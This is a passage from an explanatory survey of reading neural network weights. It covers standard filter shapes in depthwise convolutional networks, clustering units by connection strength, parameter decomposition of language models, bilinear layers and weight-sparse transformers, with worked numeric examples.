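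The mix of shapes varies with depth. In ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, spot detectors dominate the early layers, and crosses make up almost all of the last layer. EfficientNet-B4 has few crosses, but one of its layers has many solid squares, positioned off-centre towards one corner. Squares also appeared in two more copies that the researchers trained from different random starting weights, so they do not seem to be an accident of one training run. In one layer of HorNet-Tiny, almost no filter fits any cluster, for unknown reasons.

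ConvMixer's low score may be due to noise, since its filters look like rough versions of the same shapes. To test this, the researchers trained a copy whose filters started out as spots, edges, lines and crosses. After 50 passes through the data, it reached 69.01% accuracy, compared with 66.35% for a copy with ordinary random starting weights. In the first copy, 96.03% of the filters fitted the clusters, but this is weak evidence because they started with those shapes and appear to have changed little. The accuracy gain is more interesting, although it comes from a single run.

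In another experiment, a ConvMixer trained on only ten ImageNet classes, without any of the usual measures against overfitting, learned filters with no clear patterns. Training on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of photographs in ten classes, gave the same result. The architecture alone therefore does not produce the patterns, and varied training images seem to matter.

### Replacing every filter with one of eight

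If a label leaves up to half of a filter's variation unexplained, the network might depend on the part the label omits. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the filters of trained networks with a few standard shapes and measuring how much accuracy the networks lost.

For each trained filter f, they look for the template t and the numbers a and b that make a × t + b as close as possible to f. If the template is centred and has length 1, then a is the dot product of t and f, and b is the mean of f.

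For example, a filter might have three weights, (1, 7, 2), and the two templates might be a spot, (−1, 2, −1)/√6, and an edge, (−1, 0, 1)/√2. Scaling each template to fit the filter and adding the filter's mean, 3.33, gives (1.5, 7, 1.5) for the spot and (2.83, 3.33, 3.83) for the edge. The spot version is much closer to the original filter, so it replaces it. This keeps the peak but loses the slight difference between the two sides.

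The researchers began with 50 templates, decoded from evenly spaced points along a line in an autoencoder's latent space. They then ran a greedy search on ConvNeXtV2-Tiny. At each step, they measured the network's accuracy with each remaining template removed in turn, then dropped the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly steady until about ten templates remained. They added four close variants of each of the ten and searched again, which left eight "master key filters".

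The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, after replacement and without any retraining.

| Network | Filters replaced | Original | 50 evenly spaced | 25 evenly spaced | 10 evenly spaced | 8 from the search | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-Pico | 2,944 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 23.4 | 73.1 | 0.11 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 1.0 | 76.7 | 0.10 |
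| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 18,048 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 72.8 | 1.4 | 79.3 | 0.10 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Large | 27,072 | 85.8 | 83.2 | 79.6 | 3.0 | 81.2 | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Huge | 49,632 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 2.0 | 82.8 | 0.09 |
| HorNet-Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 0.96 |
| HorNet-Small | 17,232 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 70.5 | 78.1 | 1.0 |

This is a demanding test because the rest of the network cannot adapt. ConvNeXtV2-Huge loses only 3.5 points when eight shapes replace almost 50,000 filters. Still, Huge makes about a quarter more mistakes and Tiny over a third more, so the trained filters contain some detail that the networks use.

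The random templates are a weak comparison. A random template resembles hardly any trained filter, so its best-fitting copy is nearly flat and the spatial pattern disappears. Accuracy then falls to about 0.1%, which is chance level for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This shows that the networks depend on their spatial patterns, but not that they depend on these eight in particular. The ten evenly spaced templates are a better comparison because they are realistic filter shapes. ConvNeXtV2-Tiny still reaches only 1.0% accuracy with them, so the choice of templates matters.

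Tiny's 76.7% probably overstates how well the method works, because the search used Tiny's accuracy to choose the templates. The other networks are a fairer test. The eight chosen templates beat the 25 evenly spaced ones in every ConvNeXtV2 model but do worse in both HorNet models. The chosen templates transfer to a different architecture, though they seem partly specific to the family they came from.

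Here are the central nine weights of four of the eight filters:

```
Filter 4             Filter 5             Filter 7             Filter 8
 0.03 -0.05  0.00     0.19  0.02 -0.17    -0.04 -0.06 -0.05    -0.02  0.16 -0.01
 0.87 -0.35 -0.30     0.54 -0.03 -0.53    -0.01  0.98 -0.02     0.16  0.92  0.15
 0.05 -0.01 -0.05     0.19  0.01 -0.22    -0.05 -0.07 -0.06    -0.03  0.15 -0.03
```

The columns of Filter 5 add up to 0.92, 0 and −0.92. It is nearly the vertical-edge filter from the earlier examples with its signs reversed, and it gives 4.6 on the patch that is bright on the left. Filter 6 does the same for horizontal edges. Filters 1 to 4 compare a pixel with its neighbour, each in a different direction. Filter 7 sharpens the image by subtracting a little of the surroundings from the central pixel, and Filter 8 blurs the image slightly.

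Babaiee and colleagues also trained new networks in which the eight shapes stayed fixed. The channel-mixing weights that follow can absorb the multiplier a, so only the constant b remained trainable in each filter. ConvNeXtV2-Tiny reached 82.7% this way, compared with 82.5% for the normal network and 82.9% for one with an extra stage of pretraining. HorNet-Tiny reached 81.8%, compared with 82.3% for the normal network.

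On small datasets, the fixed filters often did better than trained ones. On a set of pet photographs, ConvNeXt-Femto, a very small model, scored 66.4% with the fixed filters, 36.3% with trainable filters, and 56.0% with filters copied from an ImageNet network. On the larger CIFAR-10, the fixed filters scored slightly below both alternatives. The researchers report no error bars because repeated training on ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

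Training with fixed filters shows that eight shapes are enough for a good classifier when all the other weights can adjust to them, much as the handmade curve circuit showed that a simple design is enough to detect curves. It provides little evidence about whether an existing network's filters are copies of those shapes, and the replacement figures are better evidence on that point.

### From eight grids to a formula

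Each of the eight filters is still a grid of 49 numbers. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters"*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced the grids with formulas from scale-space theory, which studies how images change when blurred. Earlier work in that theory had started from properties a vision system should have, such as treating all positions alike, and derived that the filters in its first layer should be Gaussians and their derivatives.

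The researchers treated the absolute values of each filter's weights as a distribution and computed its mean position and spread. All eight filters line up closely with the horizontal and vertical axes. Filters 5 to 8 are centred to within a tenth of a pixel. Filters 1 to 4 are off-centre by 0.56 to 0.69 of a pixel, close to the half pixel expected if they subtracted one pixel from the next.

This led to a short description of each filter. Filters 1 to 4 blur the image slightly and take the difference between neighbouring pixels. Filters 5 and 6 blur it more and take the difference between the pixels on either side of the centre. Filter 7 subtracts a fraction of the Laplacian, a sum of second derivatives that measures how far a point differs from its surroundings. Filter 8 only blurs the image. Most of the formulas need just one or two numbers, which set the width of the blur (about 0.6 pixels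 for Filter 8).

Lindeberg and colleagues tried six ways of fitting these widths, each time replacing the filters of ConvNeXtV2-Tiny as before. Without retraining, accuracy ranged from 60.97% to 65.70%. The best method matched the spread of each filter rather than minimizing the difference between the weights, so a formula closer to the original weights is not always a better replacement.

Averaged over three runs, the network trained with the best formulas fixed reached 82.54%, compared with 82.79% for the original and 82.70% for the eight extracted filters. The new network still depended on earlier training, however, because a fully trained network determined which channel received which filter and the remaining weights came from a pretrained model.

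The researchers take the 82.54% as evidence that scale-space filters approximate the learned ones very well. I think this overstates the result. Without retraining, the network's accuracy with the formulas is 17 points below the original and 11 points below its accuracy with the extracted filters. The formulas smooth away irregularities that evidently affect the accuracy of a network trained with them, even if a retrained network doesn't need them.

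Their counts also show that some filter types are much more common than others. Of the 6,624 filters in ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, 4,176 best match Filter 8, a slight blur, and 915 best match Filter 7, which sharpens. So over three quarters of the filters have a single peak (or dip) at the centre, and the rest best match one of the six edge and difference filters. When training can adjust the blur width, it varies a lot between filters of the Filter 8 type, but allowing this adjustment raises accuracy by only 0.06 points.

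### What the filter shapes leave unread

The depthwise filters of ConvNeXtV2-Tiny contain about 325,000 weights, and the whole network has about 28 million. Classifying 97% of the filters therefore describes roughly 1% of the weights. Most of the others mix channels, and they cannot be clustered by shape because each one is a single number with no spatial pattern.

Channel mixing also determines what a filter's input represents. As with any grid in a deeper layer, we can see from the shape how the layer compares neighbouring positions, but not what it compares. We learn even less from filter 8, since it passes its channel on almost unchanged.

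If the same eight filter shapes can serve every layer, then early and late layers must differ mostly in their mixing weights and in which channel gets which filter. This means the network distinguishes a dog from a car mostly through those weights and assignments, which are harder to read than the filter shapes.

Lindeberg and colleagues note a related limit on their own theory. A horizontal and a vertical derivative can be combined into a derivative in any direction, which would explain why the network needs no diagonal edge filters, but only if both derivatives come from the same image. In a depthwise network, each filter works on a different channel, so adding a horizontal derivative of a fur channel to a vertical derivative of a grass channel does not give a diagonal derivative. They therefore apply the explanation to the population of filters as a whole, not to individual filters.

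### Grouping units by connection strength

The other approach looks for modules and ignores the shapes of the filters. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) turns a network into a graph with one node per unit. Two units in adjacent layers share an edge, whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute weights in the grid that connects two channels. The graph leaves out the biases.

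A good module has strong edges inside it and weak edges to the rest of the network. Filan and colleagues measure this with the normalized cut, or n-cut. For each group of units, they divide the total strength of the edges leaving the group by the total strength of all edges attached to its members, counting each edge inside the group twice because it connects two members. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions over all the groups, so a lower value means better-separated groups.

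Suppose inputs x1 and x2 feed units A and B. The connections from x1 to A and from x2 to B each have strength 5, and the other two each have strength 1. The strengths of each unit's connections then add up to 6.

| Groups | Strength crossing between them | Total strength per group | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x1, A} and {x2, B} | 2 | 12 | 2/12 + 2/12 = 0.33 |
| {x1, B} and {x2, A} | 10 | 12 | 10/12 + 10/12 = 1.67 |
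| {x1, x2} and {A, B} | 12 | 12 | 12/12 + 12/12 = 2 |

A large network has too many possible groupings of units to try them all, so researchers use spectral clustering to find a good one. The algorithm puts the connection strengths between units in one matrix and each unit's total connection strength on the diagonal of a second matrix, D. It subtracts the first matrix from D, divides each row by that unit's total, and finds the resulting matrix's eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every unit one coordinate, and units with strong mutual connections tend to get similar coordinates. K-means then groups units whose coordinates are close together.

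In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same value for all four units. The next smallest is 1/3, and its eigenvector is 1 for x1 and A and −1 for x2 and B, which matches the best grouping.

A few very large weights could produce a low n-cut wherever they lie. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network in the same way, and repeat this 50 times. They count a network as clusterable relative to its weights if its n-cut is lower than in all 50 shuffles. The four-unit example would fail this test, because two of the six ways to place its two 5s and two 1s produce equally good groups.

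The graph discards the signs of the weights, which matter to the computation. In the network for |x1 − x2|, all six connections then have strength 1, so the graph shows no modules even though the two hidden units compute different functions. Rescaling a unit's weights in a way that preserves the network's function still changes the edges, and possibly the clusters. When training networks to be more clusterable, the researchers correct for this by rescaling every hidden unit to a standard size.

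### How clusterable trained networks are

Filan and colleagues usually divided networks into 12 groups. Dividing the n-cut by 12 then gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. The table shows some of their results for fully connected networks, a small convolutional network and a version of VGG. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. Dropout switches off random units during training, pruning removes 90% of the weights, and L1 and L2 regularization penalize large weights in different ways.

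| Network and dataset | Training | n-cut | Average after shuffling | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | no extras | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | L1 and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
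| Small convolutional, MNIST | L2 | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | no extras | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The results for fully connected networks are consistent as long as training does not penalize large weights, but those for convolutional networks depend heavily on the training method. Six larger networks trained on ImageNet, from the VGG, ResNet and Inception families, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. Some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, compared with an average of 4.185 after shuffling.

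Clustering better than shuffled networks is also a weak standard for calling a group of units a module. In the fully connected network trained with dropout and pruning, about 70% of a typical group's connection strength goes to units outside the group, compared with about 77% after shuffling. Someone who studied one of these groups in isolation would miss most of its inputs and outputs.

The structure seems to come from learning. When Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 random images with random labels, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. With only 3,000 such images, networks without dropout memorized all the labels, and in all ten runs the network was more clusterable than every one of its shuffled versions.

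### Whether the groups have different functions

Strong connections within a cluster do not prove that the cluster has a distinct function. Filan and colleagues trained networks on tasks that should encourage different parts to specialise, but they did not examine what individual clusters compute.

In one task, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. Part of the network could process the left digit while another part processed the right. In the comparison task, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to identify it. Before pruning, all five networks trained on the addition task had lower n-cuts than every shuffled version of their weights, but only two of the five trained on the comparison task did. When pictures of clothes replaced the digits, the counts were five and four. The n-cuts were not consistently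 lower for the addition task than for the comparison task.

Another experiment gave evidence against specialized regions. The researchers mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. If separate regions handled the two kinds of image, a network trained on the mixture should be more clusterable than one trained on either kind alone. With pruning but no dropout, the average n-cut for the mixture was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. The line images are artificial, and the researchers are cautious about generalizing from them.

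The researchers also created clusters without giving them a purpose. Before training, they assigned each hidden unit one of ten tags at random, then strengthened the connections between units with the same tag and weakened the others. After training on MNIST and pruning, these fully connected networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, far below the 9.20 average for their shuffled versions, and were about as accurate as usual. Some of that structure presumably survives from the random tags, which had nothing to do with digits. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks.

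Clustering by activations instead groups units by their behaviour, putting together those that tend to be active on the same inputs, whether or not they are connected. Its results therefore depend on the inputs chosen. Detectors for wheels and car windows might be grouped together just because photographs of cars contain both. A unit that strongly inhibits another would probably be put in a different group from it, even though the weight graph has a strong edge between them. Filan and colleagues mention that Lu and Ester grouped the units of a hidden layer and found functionally related groups that were important for classification.

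One direct test of a weight-based cluster is to switch off its units, see whether the network loses one particular ability, and compare the damage with that from switching off the same number of random units. This test requires running the network on inputs, so it can't be done from the weights alone.

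## Reading the weights of language models

Unlike convolutional filters, the weights of a language model have no spatial shape that a person can look at. A typical weight links a coordinate of one vector to a coordinate of another, and nobody knows in advance what either coordinate stands for.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, using several heads in parallel. A head's query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately with ordinary neurons. Finally, the unembedding matrix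 converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Superposition and rotated coordinates

Suppose a model has to represent three features with only two coordinates of the residual stream. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

```
feature 1:  ( 1.00,  0.00)
feature 2:  (-0.50,  0.87)
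feature 3:  (-0.50, -0.87)
```

A neuron with a ReLU can detect feature 2 if its weights are (−0.50, 0.87). The dot product is 1 for feature 2 and −0.5 for each of the others, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron's first weight has no clear meaning on its own. It lowers the dot product for feature 1 and raises it equally for features 2 and 3, and only the second weight distinguishes those two. When features 2 and 3 occur together, the neuron's activation drops from 1 to 0.5, so superposition works better for features that rarely occur together.

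In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe the hypothesis that a dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, may approximate a much larger network with few connections. Each of the dense model's weights would then take part in many of the larger network's computations.

A second obstacle is that some internal coordinates are arbitrary. Take a head with two internal coordinates whose value and output matrices together pass a vector on unchanged. Both of these pairs do that:

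```
          value matrix      output matrix
Pair 1    1.00   0.00        1.00   0.00
          0.00   1.00        0.00   1.00

Pair 2    0.71  -0.71        0.71   0.71
          0.71   0.71       -0.71   0.71
```

The second pair rotates the vector by 45 degrees, then rotates it back. The model's output is the same for every input with either pair, or with any other angle, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer one. Doubling and halving weights in the network for |x1 − x2| was a milder case of the same problem. In many transformers, rotating the whole residual stream also leaves the output unchanged, provided that every matrix connected to it is rotated to match.

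MLP neurons can't be rotated without changing the output, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. A neuron may therefore be a reasonable unit to study even when none of its individual weights is.

### Splitting a matrix into subcomponents

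Parameter decomposition looks for a better unit than the single weight. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, called parameter subcomponents. For example:

```
3  1       2  2       1 -1
1  3   =   2  2   +  -1  1
```

On the input (1, 1), the full matrix gives (4, 4), all of it from the first piece. On (1, −1), it gives (2, −2), all of it from the second. If the matrix receives only multiples of these two inputs, each input needs only one piece. Splitting the matrix into its two rows would also give pieces that add up to the full matrix, but every input would need both.

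Each piece here has rank one, which means that it is the product of a column U and a row Vᵀ. It takes the dot product of the input with V and outputs that number times U. The general form is

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce. The singular value decomposition, which Praggastis and colleagues applied to convolutional layers, would find the same two pieces in this example. But its patterns must lie at right angles, and a matrix can't have more of them than it has rows or columns. It therefore can't separate three features packed into two coordinates. Parameter decomposition drops both restrictions and uses the model's behaviour to choose among the many sums that are possible.

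In January 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component was a vector with one entry for every parameter in the network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the network's memory. The method used gradients to estimate which components mattered on a given input. In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which uses rank-one matrices as components and tests their importance by removing them at random. Researchers applied SPD to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

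The next step came from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and applied it to the attention and MLP matrices of a whole language model. They require four things of a decomposition:

- The components must add up to the original weights. The remainder Δ guarantees this, and a penalty keeps it small.
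- Each input should need as few components as possible.
- The needed components must be enough to reproduce the model's output, whatever happens to the others. Braun and colleagues treat this as a test of mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that an explanation describes the computation the model performs and doesn't merely match its outputs.
- Each component should be simple. Otherwise the whole model could count as one component and satisfy the other three requirements.

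### How VPD learns what an input needs

A second network, trained together with the subcomponents, estimates which of them are necessary for each input. For every subcomponent at every token, it outputs a causal importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1, runs the model with the altered weights, and penalizes changes in its predictions. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays unchanged, one with importance 0.3 can be reduced to as little as 30% of its strength, and one with importance 0 can be removed entirely. Another penalty pushes all the importances down, which discourages the second network from marking every subcomponent as necessary.

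Removing all the unneeded subcomponents together would be an easier test, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose subcomponent A adds 5 to a score and B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem irrelevant, even though removing only one shifts the score by 5.

Thousands of subcomponents have too many combinations to test them all. SPD draws the numbers m at random. VPD does this too, but it also repeatedly adjusts m in the direction that damages the predictions most, to search for a harmful combination.

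A rank-one subcomponent is not necessarily simple. Two subcomponents with the same U and different V add up to another rank-one matrix, U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ, so the method could merge two unrelated detectors. VPD discourages such merging by adding a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency with which inputs require a subcomponent.

### A four-layer language model in about 10,000 pieces

Braun and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, and left out the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. Processing a token required 205 of these on average, or about 2%. When they repeated the decomposition with limits between half and four times the original,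 the number in use stayed about the same, so it doesn't simply reflect the limit they set.

The decomposition is not much shorter than the original. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors with 1,536 to 3,840 numbers between them, depending on the matrix, so the 9,972 in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. Its advantage is that only a small part of it matters at any one token, and that part is often recognisable. For example, one subcomponent is active on "and", "or" and "but", and another on newlines.

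The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text without Δ. Cross-entropy loss is the average penalty for giving the true next token a low probability. The last column gives the percentage of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents used | Cross-entropy loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
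| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Each one scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 corresponds to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and 2.99 to choosing among 20. The needed subcomponents therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour but lose most of what it learned late in training. For comparison, Braun and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4.

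The result is less robust to deliberate attack. The divergence from the original model's predictions (0 if they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition isn't at all robust after 160 steps, but argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. Even so, with divergences this large, many subcomponents could matter more than their importance values indicate.

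### Attention behaviours spread over several heads

The attention results are the most informative, because earlier studies usually treated a head as the smallest unit, although a computation can involve several heads. Once the query and key matrices are sums of subcomponents, a head's attention score between two tokens is a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. Each pair contributes

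(x · V_q) × (U_q · U_k) × (V_k · y)

where x is the vector of the later token and y that of the earlier one. The middle factor depends only on the weights and, because this model also rotates queries and keys according to their positions, on the distance between the two tokens. A rotation of the head's internal coordinates that leaves its attention scores unchanged also leaves this factor unchanged, which removes the second obstacle to reading weights. Braun and colleagues do take one statistic from data, the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation.

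The researchers studied an early layer that uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents. One query-key pair, needed at almost every token, interacts strongly when tokens are close together and weakly or negatively when they are far apart. It directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the other query subcomponents had little effect.

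The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that is active on punctuation, brackets and newlines. This pair directs attention back to the last syntactic boundary, over a range that varies between heads. A third behaviour is detecting phrases such as "there is" and "it is". Its query subcomponent is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs. One of its two key subcomponents is active on "it", and the other on "there", "here" or "it". This detection produces false positives, since a verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

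Tracing a complete prediction was harder. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues first searched, without an adversary, for a small set of subcomponents that keeps this prediction, and found that six were enough. They form two pathways, one that carries femaleness from "princess" to "lost" and one that responds to the verb and favours a pronoun. These six alone raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, which is suspicious because it is higher than the full model's. The probability falls below 0.0005 when an adversary chooses which of the other subcomponents to bring back. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the worst case was 0.443. The six subcomponents are sufficient for the answer on their own, but much of the model's computation lies outside them.

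Editing provides another test. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a subcomponent that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ";)" and ":(". The researchers rewrote its output to favour the letter "o", and the model then completed all emoticons as shocked faces. The edit's unintended changes were about as small as those from fine-tuning (further training on examples), but fine-tuning performed better overall.

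One objection to VPD is that it depends on components being idle most of the time, whereas the circuits that matter most for safety might be active on many tokens. The pair that attends to recent tokens shows that VPD can find a behaviour that is almost always on, but the method would have little basis for separating two circuits in the same layer if both were needed at every token. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask more broadly whether a learned decomposition reflects the model's computation or the pressures of the training objective. VPD partly answers this by requiring the pieces to add up to the real weights, which an ordinary surrogate can't do. But many decompositions meet that requirement, so the choice among them still depends on the penalties and the data.

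### Bilinear layers and their eigenvectors

Another way to make weights readable is to change the layer they belong to. The activation function is what makes an MLP layer hard to read as a whole, as the expanded weights of the network for |x1 − x2| showed. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues study layers without an activation function. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the same input:

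h = (w · x)(v · x)

Expanding the product gives a coefficient for every pair of inputs. For each output, these coefficients form a matrix B, whose entry in row i and column j is the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ. If the layer has several outputs, their matrices stack into a third-order tensor. Because xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, the researchers can average the entries for (i, j) and (j, i) to make each matrix symmetric.

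A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this works. Let the first output be (x1 − x2)(x1 − x2) and the second x1 × x2. The tensor then has two slices:

```
Output 1       Output 2
 1  -1         0.0  0.5
-1   1         0.5  0.0
```

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Each output is the sum, over unit-length eigenvectors, of the eigenvalue times the squared dot product of the input and the eigenvector. The first slice has eigenvalue 2 for (1, −1)/√2 and eigenvalue 0 for (1, 1)/√2. The output is therefore 2 × ((x1 − x2)/√2)², or (x1 − x2)², which depends only on the difference between the inputs.

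The second slice has eigenvalue 0.5 for (1, 1)/√2 and −0.5 for (1, −1)/√2, which gives

x1 × x2 = 0.25(x1 + x2)² − 0.25(x1 − x2)²

So this output rises when the inputs share a sign and falls when they have opposite signs. For the four input pairs made of 0s and 1s, the first output is 0, 1, 1 and 0, the same as the ReLU network for |x1 − x2|. At (2, 0) it is 4 instead of 2, because a bilinear layer computes squares and products, so it can't compute an absolute value exactly. But the bilinear layer's weights describe the whole function, and paths don't cancel misleadingly. Doubling w and halving v also leaves the tensor unchanged.

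Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors often account for most of an output in image classifiers and language models. They used these eigenvectors to construct images that fool a classifier and to identify small language-model circuits from the weights alone. They also report that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones.

The main drawback is that the model has to be trained with these layers, because the method can't be applied exactly to a model with ordinary activation functions. Stacking layers also complicates the algebra. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, and in a transformer the attention layers between them add more nonlinear steps. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can be chosen to be at right angles to each other, like singular vectors, so features in superposition won't generally line up with them. A single output of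 a layer with 768 inputs has 295,296 separate coefficients, so the approach depends on most eigenvalues being small.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI use an ordinary transformer but remove most of its connections during training. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They start with a dense model and gradually reduce the number of nonzero weights, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Having so few connections discourages superposition, because a neuron can't easily spread a concept over many coordinates.

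They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of neurons and coordinates that could still solve it, with everything else fixed at its average activation. At the same task accuracy, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with comparable overall performance.

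The clearest circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (neurons or coordinates) and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's activation to locate the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so it might be possible to find the circuit from the weights without choosing the task first.

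Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to fail on long nested lists. As expected, it closed them with one bracket instead of two, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This supports the proposed mechanism because the failure occurred outside the prompts used to find it. However, this circuit has far more outside connections than the first, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without data from the task.

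At a given model size, setting more weights to zero makes predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense one of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the project, describes the need to train special models as a downside worth accepting because the circuits are so clean.

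To interpret existing models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned bridges that translate between their activations. They changed a quotation-mark coordinate in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon. They call both results preliminary.

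### Pruned circuits that differ from the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated this work with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on the third. Drori then checked whether the pruned circuits did what the full model did, and found four kinds of evidence that they may not.

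In one test, the circuit had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and the same sentence about a man with "is". Pruning found about 30 nodes that solved this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version, which requires "she" or "he". In a circuit for the sensible task, one attention head originally attended to the name. After pruning, it attended equally to every token, but still worked because its remaining parts were only active on names. Pruning also changed what some nodes represented. One node detected questions after pruning, although in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question.

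The last test used sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The two people had opposite genders in all the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the time on same-gender prompts, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that gave almost no probability to the right pronoun in same-gender prompts.

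Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The experiments also set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages, and Drori concedes that averages might have given more faithful circuits. Commenters on the post disagreed about what the results mean. One compared the search to sorting through scraps of metal until one works as a screw, which doesn't show that studying real screws is pointless. Another reported the same problem in graphs made with parameter decomposition, and traced it to removing nodes that matter but cancel each other out. This commenter recommended letting an adversary decide which discarded nodes to bring back, as Braun and colleagues did with "princess". Gao and colleagues had already noted that their own test of faithfulness was imperfect. Their bracket circuit is better supported than these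 examples because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model.

### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove a single weight from the unpruned model, run the model on text from the training distribution or a close substitute, and record where its predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python rules that might describe those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

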